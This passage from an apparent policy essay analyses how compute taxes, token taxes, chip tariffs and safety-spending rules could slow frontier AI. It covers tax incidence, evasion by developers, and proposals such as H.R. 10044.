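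Suppose that models above a certain size could help terrorists make a biological weapon and that smaller ones couldn't. Near that size, h is enormous, and a tax set slightly too low would let a developer build a dangerous model. But if each additional unit of AI displaces about as many workers as the last, h for job losses is close to zero, and a slightly wrong tax does little harm. Climate change is similar, and Newell and Pizer find in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price brings several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

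Weitzman also shows that taxes gain an advantage when there are many independent producers, because the producers that can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. Frontier AI has few developers, who use similar chips and methods, so this advantage is probably small.

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object that Weitzman compares a cap only with a tax at a fixed rate, when a government could let the rate rise with the harm. They point out that a cap is an extreme version of such a tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it. A tax that follows the harm more closely does better, because developers can still act on what they know about the value of compute. When the harm is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell would tax its expected value.

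The case for a cap is weaker when nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe will happen once a developer's annual spending on R&D compute passes some point, equally likely to be anywhere between $10 billion and $110 billion. Within that range, each additional $1 billion of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, adding $10 billion of expected harm. The right tax would therefore be a constant 1,000 percent across the range. In practice, few developers would pay that much, so the tax would work much like a cap.

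*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) shares its title with Weitzman's paper but addresses a different problem, in which the regulator knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause it. Kang allows any tax schedule and judges each by its worst case. If the buyers willing to pay the most tend to cause the most harm, or if the regulator doesn't know whether they do, the best policy is a cap with no tax below it. A uniform tax is best only if those buyers tend to cause less harm. Frontier developers are among the buyers willing to pay the most for compute and may well be the most dangerous, so this result supports Calero's hard cap but not the progressive tax beneath it.

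### The first developer adds the most risk

Lester objected that the data tax, by charging a flat price per FLOP, undercharges the first company to build a new generation of AI and overcharges those that follow. The first company creates a large new risk, and companies that later build something similar add less. A flat price per litre makes sense for motorists because a thousand of them do about a thousand times as much damage as one.

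Lester suggests taxing only models that reach some fraction of the size of the largest existing model, such as 30 percent, with the tax rising the further a model exceeds that threshold. Developers would have a reason to let a rival go first, because the rival's larger model would raise the threshold. But since there may be fewer than five serious competitors, Lester thinks requiring permission from an international body would be simpler.

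Calero's progressive tax partly addresses this objection, since the company with the most R&D compute pays the highest rate. The blogger similarly rejects tradeable compute permits because they would treat a FLOP used by a start-up as equal to a more dangerous one used in frontier research.

Slowing only the leading developers helps their rivals catch up. In the illustrative schedule, the leading developer planned to have about 13 times as much compute as the small laboratory, but in the second year it has less than six times as much. A closer race could make developers less willing to delay a release for safety testing.

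### Relabelling research as customer service

A tax on R&D compute gives developers a reason to describe research as something else. In the 300 percent bracket, a developer saves $3 in tax for every $1 of research compute that it records as serving customers.

The blogger suggests that auditors could start from developers' internal records, since developers already track their compute closely. Auditors could then subtract the compute used to serve customers from the total and compare the remainder with the reported R&D figure. The cap on single training runs also helps, because a developer would struggle to pass off a huge run as customer traffic.

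Some work is hard to classify even when the developer is honest, such as using one model to write training data for the next. The blogger would count any compute that the developer controls and whose output helps its research. Read literally, that rule could also cover ordinary chatbot conversations if the developer later trains on them.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that firms could escape most definitions in this field by relabelling systems or making minor design changes. One alternative they discuss is to tax everything a firm does in data centres if it markets itself as selling AI. Firms would have much less to relabel, but the tax would also raise the price of using AI, which a government worried mainly about frontier research might not want.

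### Splitting up and moving abroad

Progressive rates give companies a reason to split up. If the leading developer in the illustration kept all $20 billion of its R&D compute, it would owe $26 billion as one company. Two subsidiaries with $10 billion each would owe $12 billion in total, and twenty with $1 billion each would owe nothing.

Tax authorities can prevent this by adding together the compute of companies under common ownership, as the blogger recommends. Separately owned companies would be harder to deal with. Faivre and Cen expect that a tax on AI firms could lead them to break up into specialists. For example, a developer might buy data from one supplier and algorithms from another, each small enough to stay below the threshold.

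The more familiar worry is that AI work would move abroad. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that a compute tax would push investment and innovation out of the United States. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if taxes on AI use become the main cost of running AI, a country that refuses to collect them can offer an enormous advantage.

Calero argues that a slowdown becomes practical if either the major powers agree to one or the United States gets far enough ahead of China to slow down alone. Mowshowitz suggests that a country could also require developers to prove they had paid tax on any model they sold there. This would protect domestic firms from untaxed competition in their home market, but it wouldn't stop a developer from training a model abroad and using it there, including for more AI research.

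Even if no developer relocated, other companies would use the chips that the leading developers gave up. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a tax made them rent fewer chips, cloud companies would probably lower their prices to rent out the unused ones, making compute cheaper for smaller developers and foreign rivals.

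### Better algorithms shrink the bill

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer to tax AI output, but concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. Their main criticism of a FLOP tax is that a developer that learns to do the same work with half the FLOP pays half the tax. This matters to them because it reduces the revenue available to replace what is lost to automation. It is also a problem for a tax meant to slow AI, because the tax on reaching any given capability keeps falling.

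Under progressive rates, a developer that halves its compute use cuts its tax by more than half. In the illustrative schedule, a developer that uses $20 billion of R&D compute owes $26 billion, but one that gets the same results from $10 billion owes $6 billion.

A FLOP tax also gives developers more reason to look for such savings. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which aims to make AI more efficient, lists a tax on each company's FLOP as one possible way to do so. For someone who wants to slow AI, those efficiency gains would be a worrying side effect.

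In reply, Calero proposes restricting the experiments through which developers discover better algorithms. Limits on large training runs may also help, because some methods work only at scale. For example, researchers could not have made today's reasoning techniques work on a model as small as GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. But ideas also spread between companies through published papers, so Calero acknowledges that slowing algorithmic progress might require a limit on the whole field rather than on each company.

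### Chips and methods pile up

Spending on data centres shows how fast an overhang of unused chips and methods could build up if any measure slowed AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Calero uses the overhang to argue against short pauses. Preparation is most useful in a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the problem but doesn't yet have that capability. If this window lasts while frontier compute grows from four to sixteen times today's level, it would take one year at fourfold annual growth. A six-month pause today would only postpone the window, and would shorten it if developers were still catching up when they reached it. Limiting growth to twofold a year throughout the window would double its length to two years.

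The overhang also makes a long slowdown harder to enforce. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that cost $9 billion when the government set a cap would cost $1 billion two years later. Many more companies and countries could then afford to break the cap, and they would gain more by doing so.

A tax relieves some of this pressure. In the illustrative schedule, the leading developer still more than doubles its compute from the first year to the second, so it uses some of the new chips and methods. But the tax has less effect as AI becomes more profitable. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports revenue growth that would make many tax rates easier to afford. Faivre and Cen add that firms may come to see a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on. A government that kept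 raising its rates to compensate would probably face opposition from an increasingly wealthy industry.

A long slowdown might itself limit the overhang. Chipmakers improve partly through practice and large production runs, so several years of weaker demand could slow their progress too. The blogger is not confident about this, and it would happen only if the slowdown reduced total demand for chips. A tax on research alone might not reduce total demand if customers wanted all the compute that developers gave up.

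## The 2026 token tax bill and other American AI tax plans

Calero's tax on R&D compute exists only as a blog post. Members of Congress have instead proposed taxing the tokens that AI companies sell, the receipts and electricity of data centres, and AI companies' shares. The token tax is part of H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which the Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. In an op-ed for *The American Prospect*, Casar called for an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program", so any effect on frontier research would be a by-product.

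### Who would pay

The tax would fall on certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks bills, each company would calculate two amounts every year and pay the larger one:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process
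- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies

The bill would exempt some research and nonprofit uses. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, that the double calculation stops companies from dodging the tax by redefining a token.

For tokens sold at their market price, the revenue calculation always gives the larger amount, so the real starting rate for most sales is 3 percent. The token calculation applies when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the customer pays. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses tokens worth $50, the company owes $1 on the tokens rather than 60 cents on the revenue. A company whose free chatbot earns no revenue would still owe 2 percent of the value of the chatbot's tokens.

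PRIA says the tax applies to tokens a company processes, while Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), says it applies to tokens the company sells. The difference could matter for research because developers use their own models to write code and training data. A tax on all processed tokens could cover some of that work, depending on the scope of the research exemption.

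### A rate that follows unemployment

The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent. Above that level, the rates rise with unemployment. The bill measures unemployment using U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

Linking the tax rate to job losses suits a jobs programme better than an effort to slow AI. The tax would stay at its lowest rate until many people had lost their jobs, however dangerous new models had become. It would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

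All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, whose name echoes the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a person would have to do the main duties. The bill's supporters include two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, whose members do many of the kinds of work the grants would fund.

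The bill has made little progress. The U.S. Congress' record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees, Education and Workforce, and Ways and Means. Representative Ro Khanna joined the sponsors two weeks later, but PRIA lists no votes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

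### What rate would matter

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 2 percent price rise sets users back ln 1.02 / ln 13 of a year, or about three days, and a 3 percent rise sets them back about four days. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10 percent token tax. Even that tax would set users back only about two weeks.

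The table shows how long higher rates would delay users if sellers passed on the whole tax. It also shows how much the government would collect, as a percentage of what users spent on tokens before the tax, if the price elasticity of demand were 1 or 2.

| Tax rate | Delay for users | Revenue, elasticity 1 | Revenue, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 9% | 8% |
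| 100% | 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 300% | 6 months | 75% | 19% |
| 1,200% | 12 months | 92% | 7% |

The last column illustrates Gordon and Patel's point that a tax cannot both raise a lot of money and slow AI a lot. At an elasticity of 2, revenue peaks at a rate of 100 percent. A tax that delayed users by a year would raise less than a third of that peak revenue.

At an elasticity of 1, the conflict is much weaker. Users spend the same total at any tax rate, so raising the rate increases the government's share while reducing AI use. Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for tokens over such a range of rates, and it probably rises with the rate, because a very high tax makes even inconvenient substitutes worth using.

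Casar's two aims conflict in a similar way. If the tax led companies to keep their workers, there would be less money for the jobs programme, though fewer people would need it. The starting rates are unlikely to have that effect, because when AI can do for $5 what costs $50 in wages, a 3 percent tax raises the AI's price only to $5.15.

### Lower revenue and research budgets

A developer might pay the tax itself instead of raising its prices. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is about $350 million. If the company cut its $5.6 billion compute spending by that amount, it would buy 6 percent less compute, which would delay it by about 17 days at fourfold annual growth.

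Anthropic would probably avoid cutting the compute that serves paying customers. In 2025, about 60 percent of its compute spending went to R&D. If that share still held and the whole cut came out of R&D, its R&D compute would drop by about 10 percent, causing a four-week delay.

By the same calculation, a 15 percent revenue tax would roughly halve Anthropic's R&D compute and delay its research by about six months. If Anthropic passed the tax on to customers, the delay to them would be less than three weeks. A tax on sales could therefore slow research much more than it slowed the use of AI, provided the developer absorbed the tax and had no other funding.

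Anthropic also has $131 billion in cash. At its second-quarter revenue, the 3 percent tax would take about $1.4 billion a year, or about 1 percent of that. The tax might have a larger effect through investors, who would care about future rates as well as the first one. Under H.R. 10044, the rate would be highest if AI replaced workers on a large scale, which is also when investors might otherwise expect their biggest profits. They might therefore pay less for shares today, though no one knows how much less.

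### Open-weight models set a ceiling

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A bank that does so buys no tokens, so a tax on token sales does not apply to it. H.R. 10044 addresses this gap by charging the company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if the company uses it to reduce workforce costs. Tax inspectors would need to find out why the bank had installed the model. Layoffs would be good evidence, but inspectors would find it much harder to spot vacancies that the bank never advertised.

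If enough users can escape in this way, open-weight models limit how high a token tax can usefully go. Suppose the best open-weight models are m months behind the best taxed ones in the cost of reaching any given score. Matching a taxed model then costs 13^(m/12) times as much, so users save money by switching once the tax rate exceeds:

**13^(m/12) − 1**

That rate is 90 percent with a lag of three months and 260 percent with a lag of six months. In either case the tax can delay users by no more than the lag, because at higher rates they switch to the untaxed model.

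The ceiling is less firm in practice because running a model takes engineers and chips, whether owned or rented, so small firms may keep paying for a taxed service. A cloud company that sold access to an open-weight model would apparently owe the tax too, since PRIA lists sellers of access among the taxpayers. Banks, manufacturers and software firms with their own technical staff could more easily switch to running models themselves, and they are among the customers most able to automate jobs.

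Each customer who leaves also reduces a frontier developer's revenue. That might slow the developer's research a little, but it would not slow the spread of AI, and it would give companies more reason to improve open-weight models.

### Taxes on data centres and electricity

On the day Casar introduced the token tax, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan to tax the gross receipts of American data centre operators. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Wyden's priority for the money is to help people harmed by the economic changes expected from AI. The plan doesn't define the rate, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours simpler taxes. The plan would exempt small data centres and companies' own IT departments, and impose a minimum tax on the largest users of data centres.

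Wyden would also stop data centre owners from deducting the full cost of their equipment in the first year. If a profitable company had to spread the deduction for a server evenly over five years, the server would in effect cost about 3 percent more, assuming the 21 percent corporate tax rate and 8 percent interest. With fourfold annual growth and an elasticity of 1, that would cause a delay of about a week. The Tax Foundation objects that neither this plan nor a similar Senate bill would cover data centres abroad, so both could push investment overseas.

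Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly according to the energy their data centres use, and to invest the proceeds in workers. A more modest House bill from Andrea Salinas would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing and protecting public lands. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $88 million. Over ten years, the tax would total about 2 percent of the $38 billion cost of building the data centre.

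Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would also tax technology companies to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

### Sanders's tax in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies owe the public a share of their wealth because they built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses, including data centres and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year for direct payments to Americans and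 services such as health care. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in June 2026.

The tax would not raise the price of a chip or a token, and a company could pay it without spending any cash. It could still slow AI in two ways. First, investors who had lost half their stake might refuse to finance more compute, particularly if they expected another such tax. Second, the government would become a very large shareholder. The law professors who proposed the idea write in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that they want the public to have a voice inside the companies, and the fund's commissioners would have a duty to promote public safety. The commissioners could press for slower development, or favour fast growth because it raised the annual payout.

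### Thirty-four options

These plans are a small share of the available options. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, groups the options mainly by who pays. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The last five are general reforms, such as higher taxes on capital gains. Ramzanali does not recommend any option over the others. The aims in the paper include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking the power of large companies, but not slowing frontier research.

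Ramzanali also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on tokens or revenue would apply to them now, whereas a higher tax on profits would raise nothing from them until they became profitable.

### The economists' objections

Simon Johnson is the best-known economist to speak up for a compute tax, but he calls it only a lever "to consider" in the fuller quotation given by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the idea. Anton Korinek, an economist who takes the threat to jobs seriously and often appears in the same articles as Johnson, does not support one. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, he and Lee Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

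The comparison rests on a standard result in tax theory, which Albrecht attributes to Diamond and Mirrlees: governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods. A tax on compute raises the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which leaves less total output to share. The economist Pascual Restrepo makes the same objection, asking why anyone would want to "increase the cost of all of that".

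Albrecht reports that Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing AI services, with an exemption for sales to businesses. That exemption would protect production but spare most of the companies that Casar wants to tax. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government that he was open to a token tax (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*).

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford would start with the existing tax code, which already favors automation because a company with a thousand workers pays payroll taxes that a company with a thousand machines avoids. H.R. 10044 would narrow that gap only slightly, since its rate is 3 percent and American employers pay 7.65 percent of most wages in payroll tax.

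Other critics doubt the forecasts of job losses. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 points a year since the 1950s. This comparison is reassuring only if AI resembles earlier technologies. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that tax policy should stay flexible because nobody can yet predict how much AI will replace workers and how much it will help them.

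Most of these objections concern efficiency, revenue or jobs, and they are much weaker if the purpose is to slow AI. Albrecht concedes that a compute tax may be sensible for someone who just wants less of it. The steel comparison also omits the risk of catastrophe, which is the Pigouvian reason for taxing frontier models. Albrecht distrusts such arguments because people can claim an externality for almost anything, and suggests that compute's benefits to other firms might even justify a subsidy.

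Gordon and Patel would prefer to tax income from capital more heavily, because AI's gains are likely to go mostly to owners of capital and because no narrow AI tax could fix the national debt, which keeps rising in every scenario they cite. This would probably slow frontier AI even less than a token tax, since a loss-making developer owes no tax on profits and its investors would owe capital gains tax only when they sold their shares.

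## Chip tariffs and export fees, and who pays them

While those plans are pending in Congress, the United States already charges for some AI chips. In 2025 it asked for a share of the revenue from sales to China, and in January 2026 it put a tariff on certain advanced chips. The government wanted money from the exports and more chip factories at home, and did not intend either charge to slow AI. The charges still show who ends up paying a tax on chips, which economists call the tax's incidence.

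### The revenue share and the tariff

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use. That summer, officials began granting licences and said they expected 15 percent of the revenue in return. AMD, a smaller rival, faced the same terms.

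The fee would have raised only about $7.5 million by late October, because Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales (Game Industry Library, 2025). Nvidia's sales to customers billed in China had already dropped from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion in a year (Fortune, 2025). The fee can't explain that drop, because Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, as it said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

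The fee was also legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When President Trump later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent, the government collected the money as an import tariff instead. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains that chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and that the tariff is due on arrival. Importers can often reclaim tariffs on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback. The tariff order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), does not allow drawback.

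Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of this tariff on to its Chinese customers and did not expect to. The incidence formula below suggests why. Nvidia had already made or ordered the chips, and its customers could easily do without them, partly because the Chinese government was restricting purchases. But these sales were small, at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion of data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so the tariff on them was probably below $220 million.

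### The data centre exemption

The tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips the tariff covers. The order exempts chips for American data centres, research and development, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial products. A frontier developer that trains its models in the United States therefore pays no tariff on the chips it uses for this. If the tariff affects American AI at all, it probably helps slightly by making exports less profitable than domestic sales.

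*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the United States in the first half of 2026. At the full 25 percent rate, they would have owed about $36 billion.

The exemption may not last. The order required the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data centre chips by 1 July, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The report was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead firms to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The group represents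 companies that would pay the tariff, and its $450 billion total doesn't separate delay from relocation, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much AI would slow.

In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming but would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in America, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Large chip companies could probably qualify by building factories, which would eventually increase the supply of chips.

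### Supply, demand and the buyer's price

In a competitive market, where no single seller can set the price, pass-through is:

**r = e_S / (e_S + e_D)**

Here e_D is the price elasticity of demand. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price they receive rises by one percent. Suppose a small tax of T percent raises the buyer's price by x percent, so that sellers receive (T − x) percent less. Buyers cut their purchases by e_D × x percent, and sellers cut their output by e_S × (T − x) percent. These cuts must be equal because every chip sold is also bought. Solving for x gives x = T × e_S / (e_S + e_D).

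If factories are already making all the chips they can, and would still do so at a somewhat lower price, e_S is zero. Buyers then pay the same price as before, tax included, and buy just as many chips, while the tax comes out of the seller's profit. This is close to the present situation. Nvidia reports supply constraints and, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026), has warned of memory shortages.

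Over several years, supply can adjust. Lower profits give chipmakers less reason to build factories, so they make fewer chips and buyers pay more. The table shows the effect of a 25 percent tax on all AI chips if e_D is 1 and the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Elasticity of supply | Pass-through | Rise in buyer's price | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5% | 3 weeks |
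| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 7 weeks |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 10 weeks |

So a tax on chips may do nothing in its first year and much more in its fourth. But chipmakers may keep building if they expect a future government to repeal it. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so much of the supply for the next few years is already on order.

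A tax on frontier developers alone would take effect sooner, because sellers could offer the same chips to untaxed buyers. If total supply is fixed and all buyers are equally sensitive to price, the share of the tax passed on to developers equals the share of chips that untaxed buyers use. Suppose frontier developers use 40 percent of the world's AI chips and pay a 25 percent tax. Their price, including the tax, rises by 15 percent, everyone else's falls by 10 percent, and chips move from the developers to other buyers. With an elasticity of 1 and fourfold annual growth, that delays the developers by about five weeks. The effect would weaken as the developers' share of chips grew. At 80 percent, their price would rise by only 5 percent.

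### When the seller sets the price

Unlike a seller in an ordinary competitive market, Nvidia charges far more than its products cost to make. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter ending in October 2026. At that margin, a server it sells for $100 costs about $25 to make.

If supply were plentiful, a seller with this much market power would choose the most profitable price after the tax, which depends on how buyers respond to higher prices. If demand followed a straight line, buyers would become more sensitive as the price rose. The seller would then respond to a 25 percent tax by lowering its own price until buyers paid about $103, up from $100 before the tax, and sales would fall by 4 percent. If buyers were equally sensitive at every price, they would pay the full $125 and sales would fall by 26 percent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI chips.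 The difference may not matter while supply is short, since the seller can sell every chip it gets.

Nvidia's response to recent cost increases offers a hint about who would pay a tariff or export fee. The company says its prices don't generally follow short-term changes in its costs, and it expects its gross margin to slip to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter. But The Next Web (2026) reported that Nvidia has also told customers that server prices will rise by more than 15 percent from early 2027. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) links the new pricing to rising costs.

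If Nvidia kept its prices unchanged, the lower margin implies that its cost for a server priced at $100 rose by about $3. A 15 percent price increase would recover several times that amount. The comparison is loose because costs may keep climbing and the newer servers are better, but it suggests that Nvidia might absorb a tax for a few months and then pass much of it on to buyers.

### Following a tax along the chain

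This example applies a 25 percent tax to that $100 server. The factory that makes the server's main chips receives $10 and has a gross margin of 60 percent. The cloud company rents the server out for $220 over its life, with a gross margin of 24 percent. These figures are assumptions, though the cloud company's costs follow Epoch AI's estimate that servers account for 60 percent of the cost of owning a data centre. The AI developer earns $455 from customers for every $220 it spends on compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026.

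| Company | Receives | Direct costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| Nvidia | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| Cloud company | $220 | $167 | $53 |
| AI developer | $455 | $220 | $235 |

The factory could not absorb a $25 tax, because it keeps only $6. It also has little reason to accept a lower price from Nvidia, which would struggle to find another manufacturer.

Nvidia could absorb the whole tax. If buyers still paid $100, Nvidia would receive $80 and the government $20. On its data centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, the tax would come to $21.5 billion, against an operating income of $77.5 billion. Nvidia spends some of its profits helping customers buy its chips. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's costs at a planned data centre campus in Ohio, and in July it held $99 billion of equity investments. A tax could slow developers by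 leaving less money for such deals. But Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter, so it could have paid the tax by cutting dividends and share buybacks.

If Nvidia passed on the full $25, absorbing it would cost the cloud company almost half of its gross profit. The company might have to absorb it for a while, because long contracts can fix the rent it charges. Amazon and Microsoft could afford this. The smaller AI cloud companies, which Nvidia describes as unable to secure the investment-grade financing they need, would probably have to raise their rents or buy fewer servers.

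If the cloud company passed on the $25 too, the developer's compute would cost 11 percent more. On a fixed budget, that would delay the developer by about four weeks if compute grows fourfold a year. The developer has $235 left after compute, but it must also pay its staff, and Ramzanali notes that the leading AI companies make no profit. Investors could cover the difference, and development would not slow. The developer could instead raise its prices by 5.5 percent, which would delay users by about a week at the rate AI costs are now falling.

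The $25 is therefore a smaller percentage of the price at each later step. Albrecht warns that a compute tax instead compounds through the supply chain, as tariffs on car parts do. The dollar amount would grow if firms set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their costs. But the tax would still add 15 percent to the cloud company's costs, and therefore to every later price, which is less than the original 25 percent. To affect developers more, the government would have to raise the rate or collect the tax later in the supply chain.

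### Firms that make their own chips

Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on them. If Google could produce the equivalent of a $100 Nvidia server for $25, a 25 percent tax would be $6.25 on Google's server and $25 on Nvidia's, which would increase Google's cost advantage from $75 to almost $94. Anthropic and other developers can rent Google's chips, so a tax based on price would encourage them to switch, and Nvidia might have to absorb more of the tax to keep them. A fixed charge per unit of computing power would be the same for both firms.

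Any such charge needs a technical definition of the chips it covers, and chip designers can work around that definition. The American tariff, as Stan describes, applies only to chips within certain bands of performance and memory bandwidth. A company with its own design team could make chips that fall just outside those bands.

Owning a data centre also makes some taxes easier to avoid. A company that trains models on its own servers pays no rent, so it would not owe a tax on cloud rents unless the law also covered computing for the owner's own use. A tax on chip purchases would apply to the owner, but only on new chips. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, three-quarters of its compute would be new, and therefore taxed, after one year.

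### Where to collect the tax

The choice of taxpayer also determines how much computing unrelated to frontier AI the tax hits.

| Point of collection | Taxpayers | Can inspectors identify frontier training? | Harmless computing taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | A few, mostly abroad | No | Most |
| Chip sale or import | Chip designers and importers | Only from the buyer's declared use | Much |
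| Cloud or data centre | Perhaps hundreds | Partly, from the size and length of a rental | Some |
| Developer's R&D compute | Perhaps a dozen | Yes, with audits | Little |
| Tokens sold to customers | Many | No, since it taxes use | Much |

Factories and chip sales are the easiest to count. A government can also vary the charge by use. The January tariff's exemptions, for example, depend on what the importer intends to do with the chip, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. A tax meant to slow frontier AI would reverse those exemptions, charging large AI data centres and exempting hospitals and universities. But chips last for years, and a company could import them for weather forecasting and later rent them to a frontier developer.

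Cloud companies know who has rented 50,000 chips for three months, but they may not know whether the customer is training a model or serving users. Developers know exactly how they use the chips, so a tax on frontier research is best collected from them. However, they also gain the most from mislabelling that research, and some could move it abroad. Records of chip sales and cloud rentals would help auditors catch developers that underreport it.

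Alternatively, a government could tax every advanced chip and refund buyers who showed that they had not used it for frontier research. Putting the burden of proof on the buyer would make evasion harder, but a university would have to pay the tax up front and wait for its refund.

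## Requiring developers to spend a share of their budget on safety

Unlike a tax, which takes money from developers or their suppliers, a safety-spending rule leaves the money with the developer but requires that part of it be spent on safety. The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a short paper by 25 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, that *Science* published the following year. The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use.

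Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They argued that companies couldn't solve open problems, such as spotting false but convincing answers and understanding how a model works inside, simply by training bigger models. They thought more research might well bring progress because so few people had worked on these problems. Without it, developers would have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind less careful competitors.

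None of these reasons depends on slowing AI. The paper also gives no calculation for the one-third figure, which the researchers describe as comparable to spending on capabilities (work that makes models more powerful).

Recent proposals set the share in compute rather than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum shares for safety research and for serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead considers a limit on capability research and describes how to verify it.

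### OpenAI's promise and current spending

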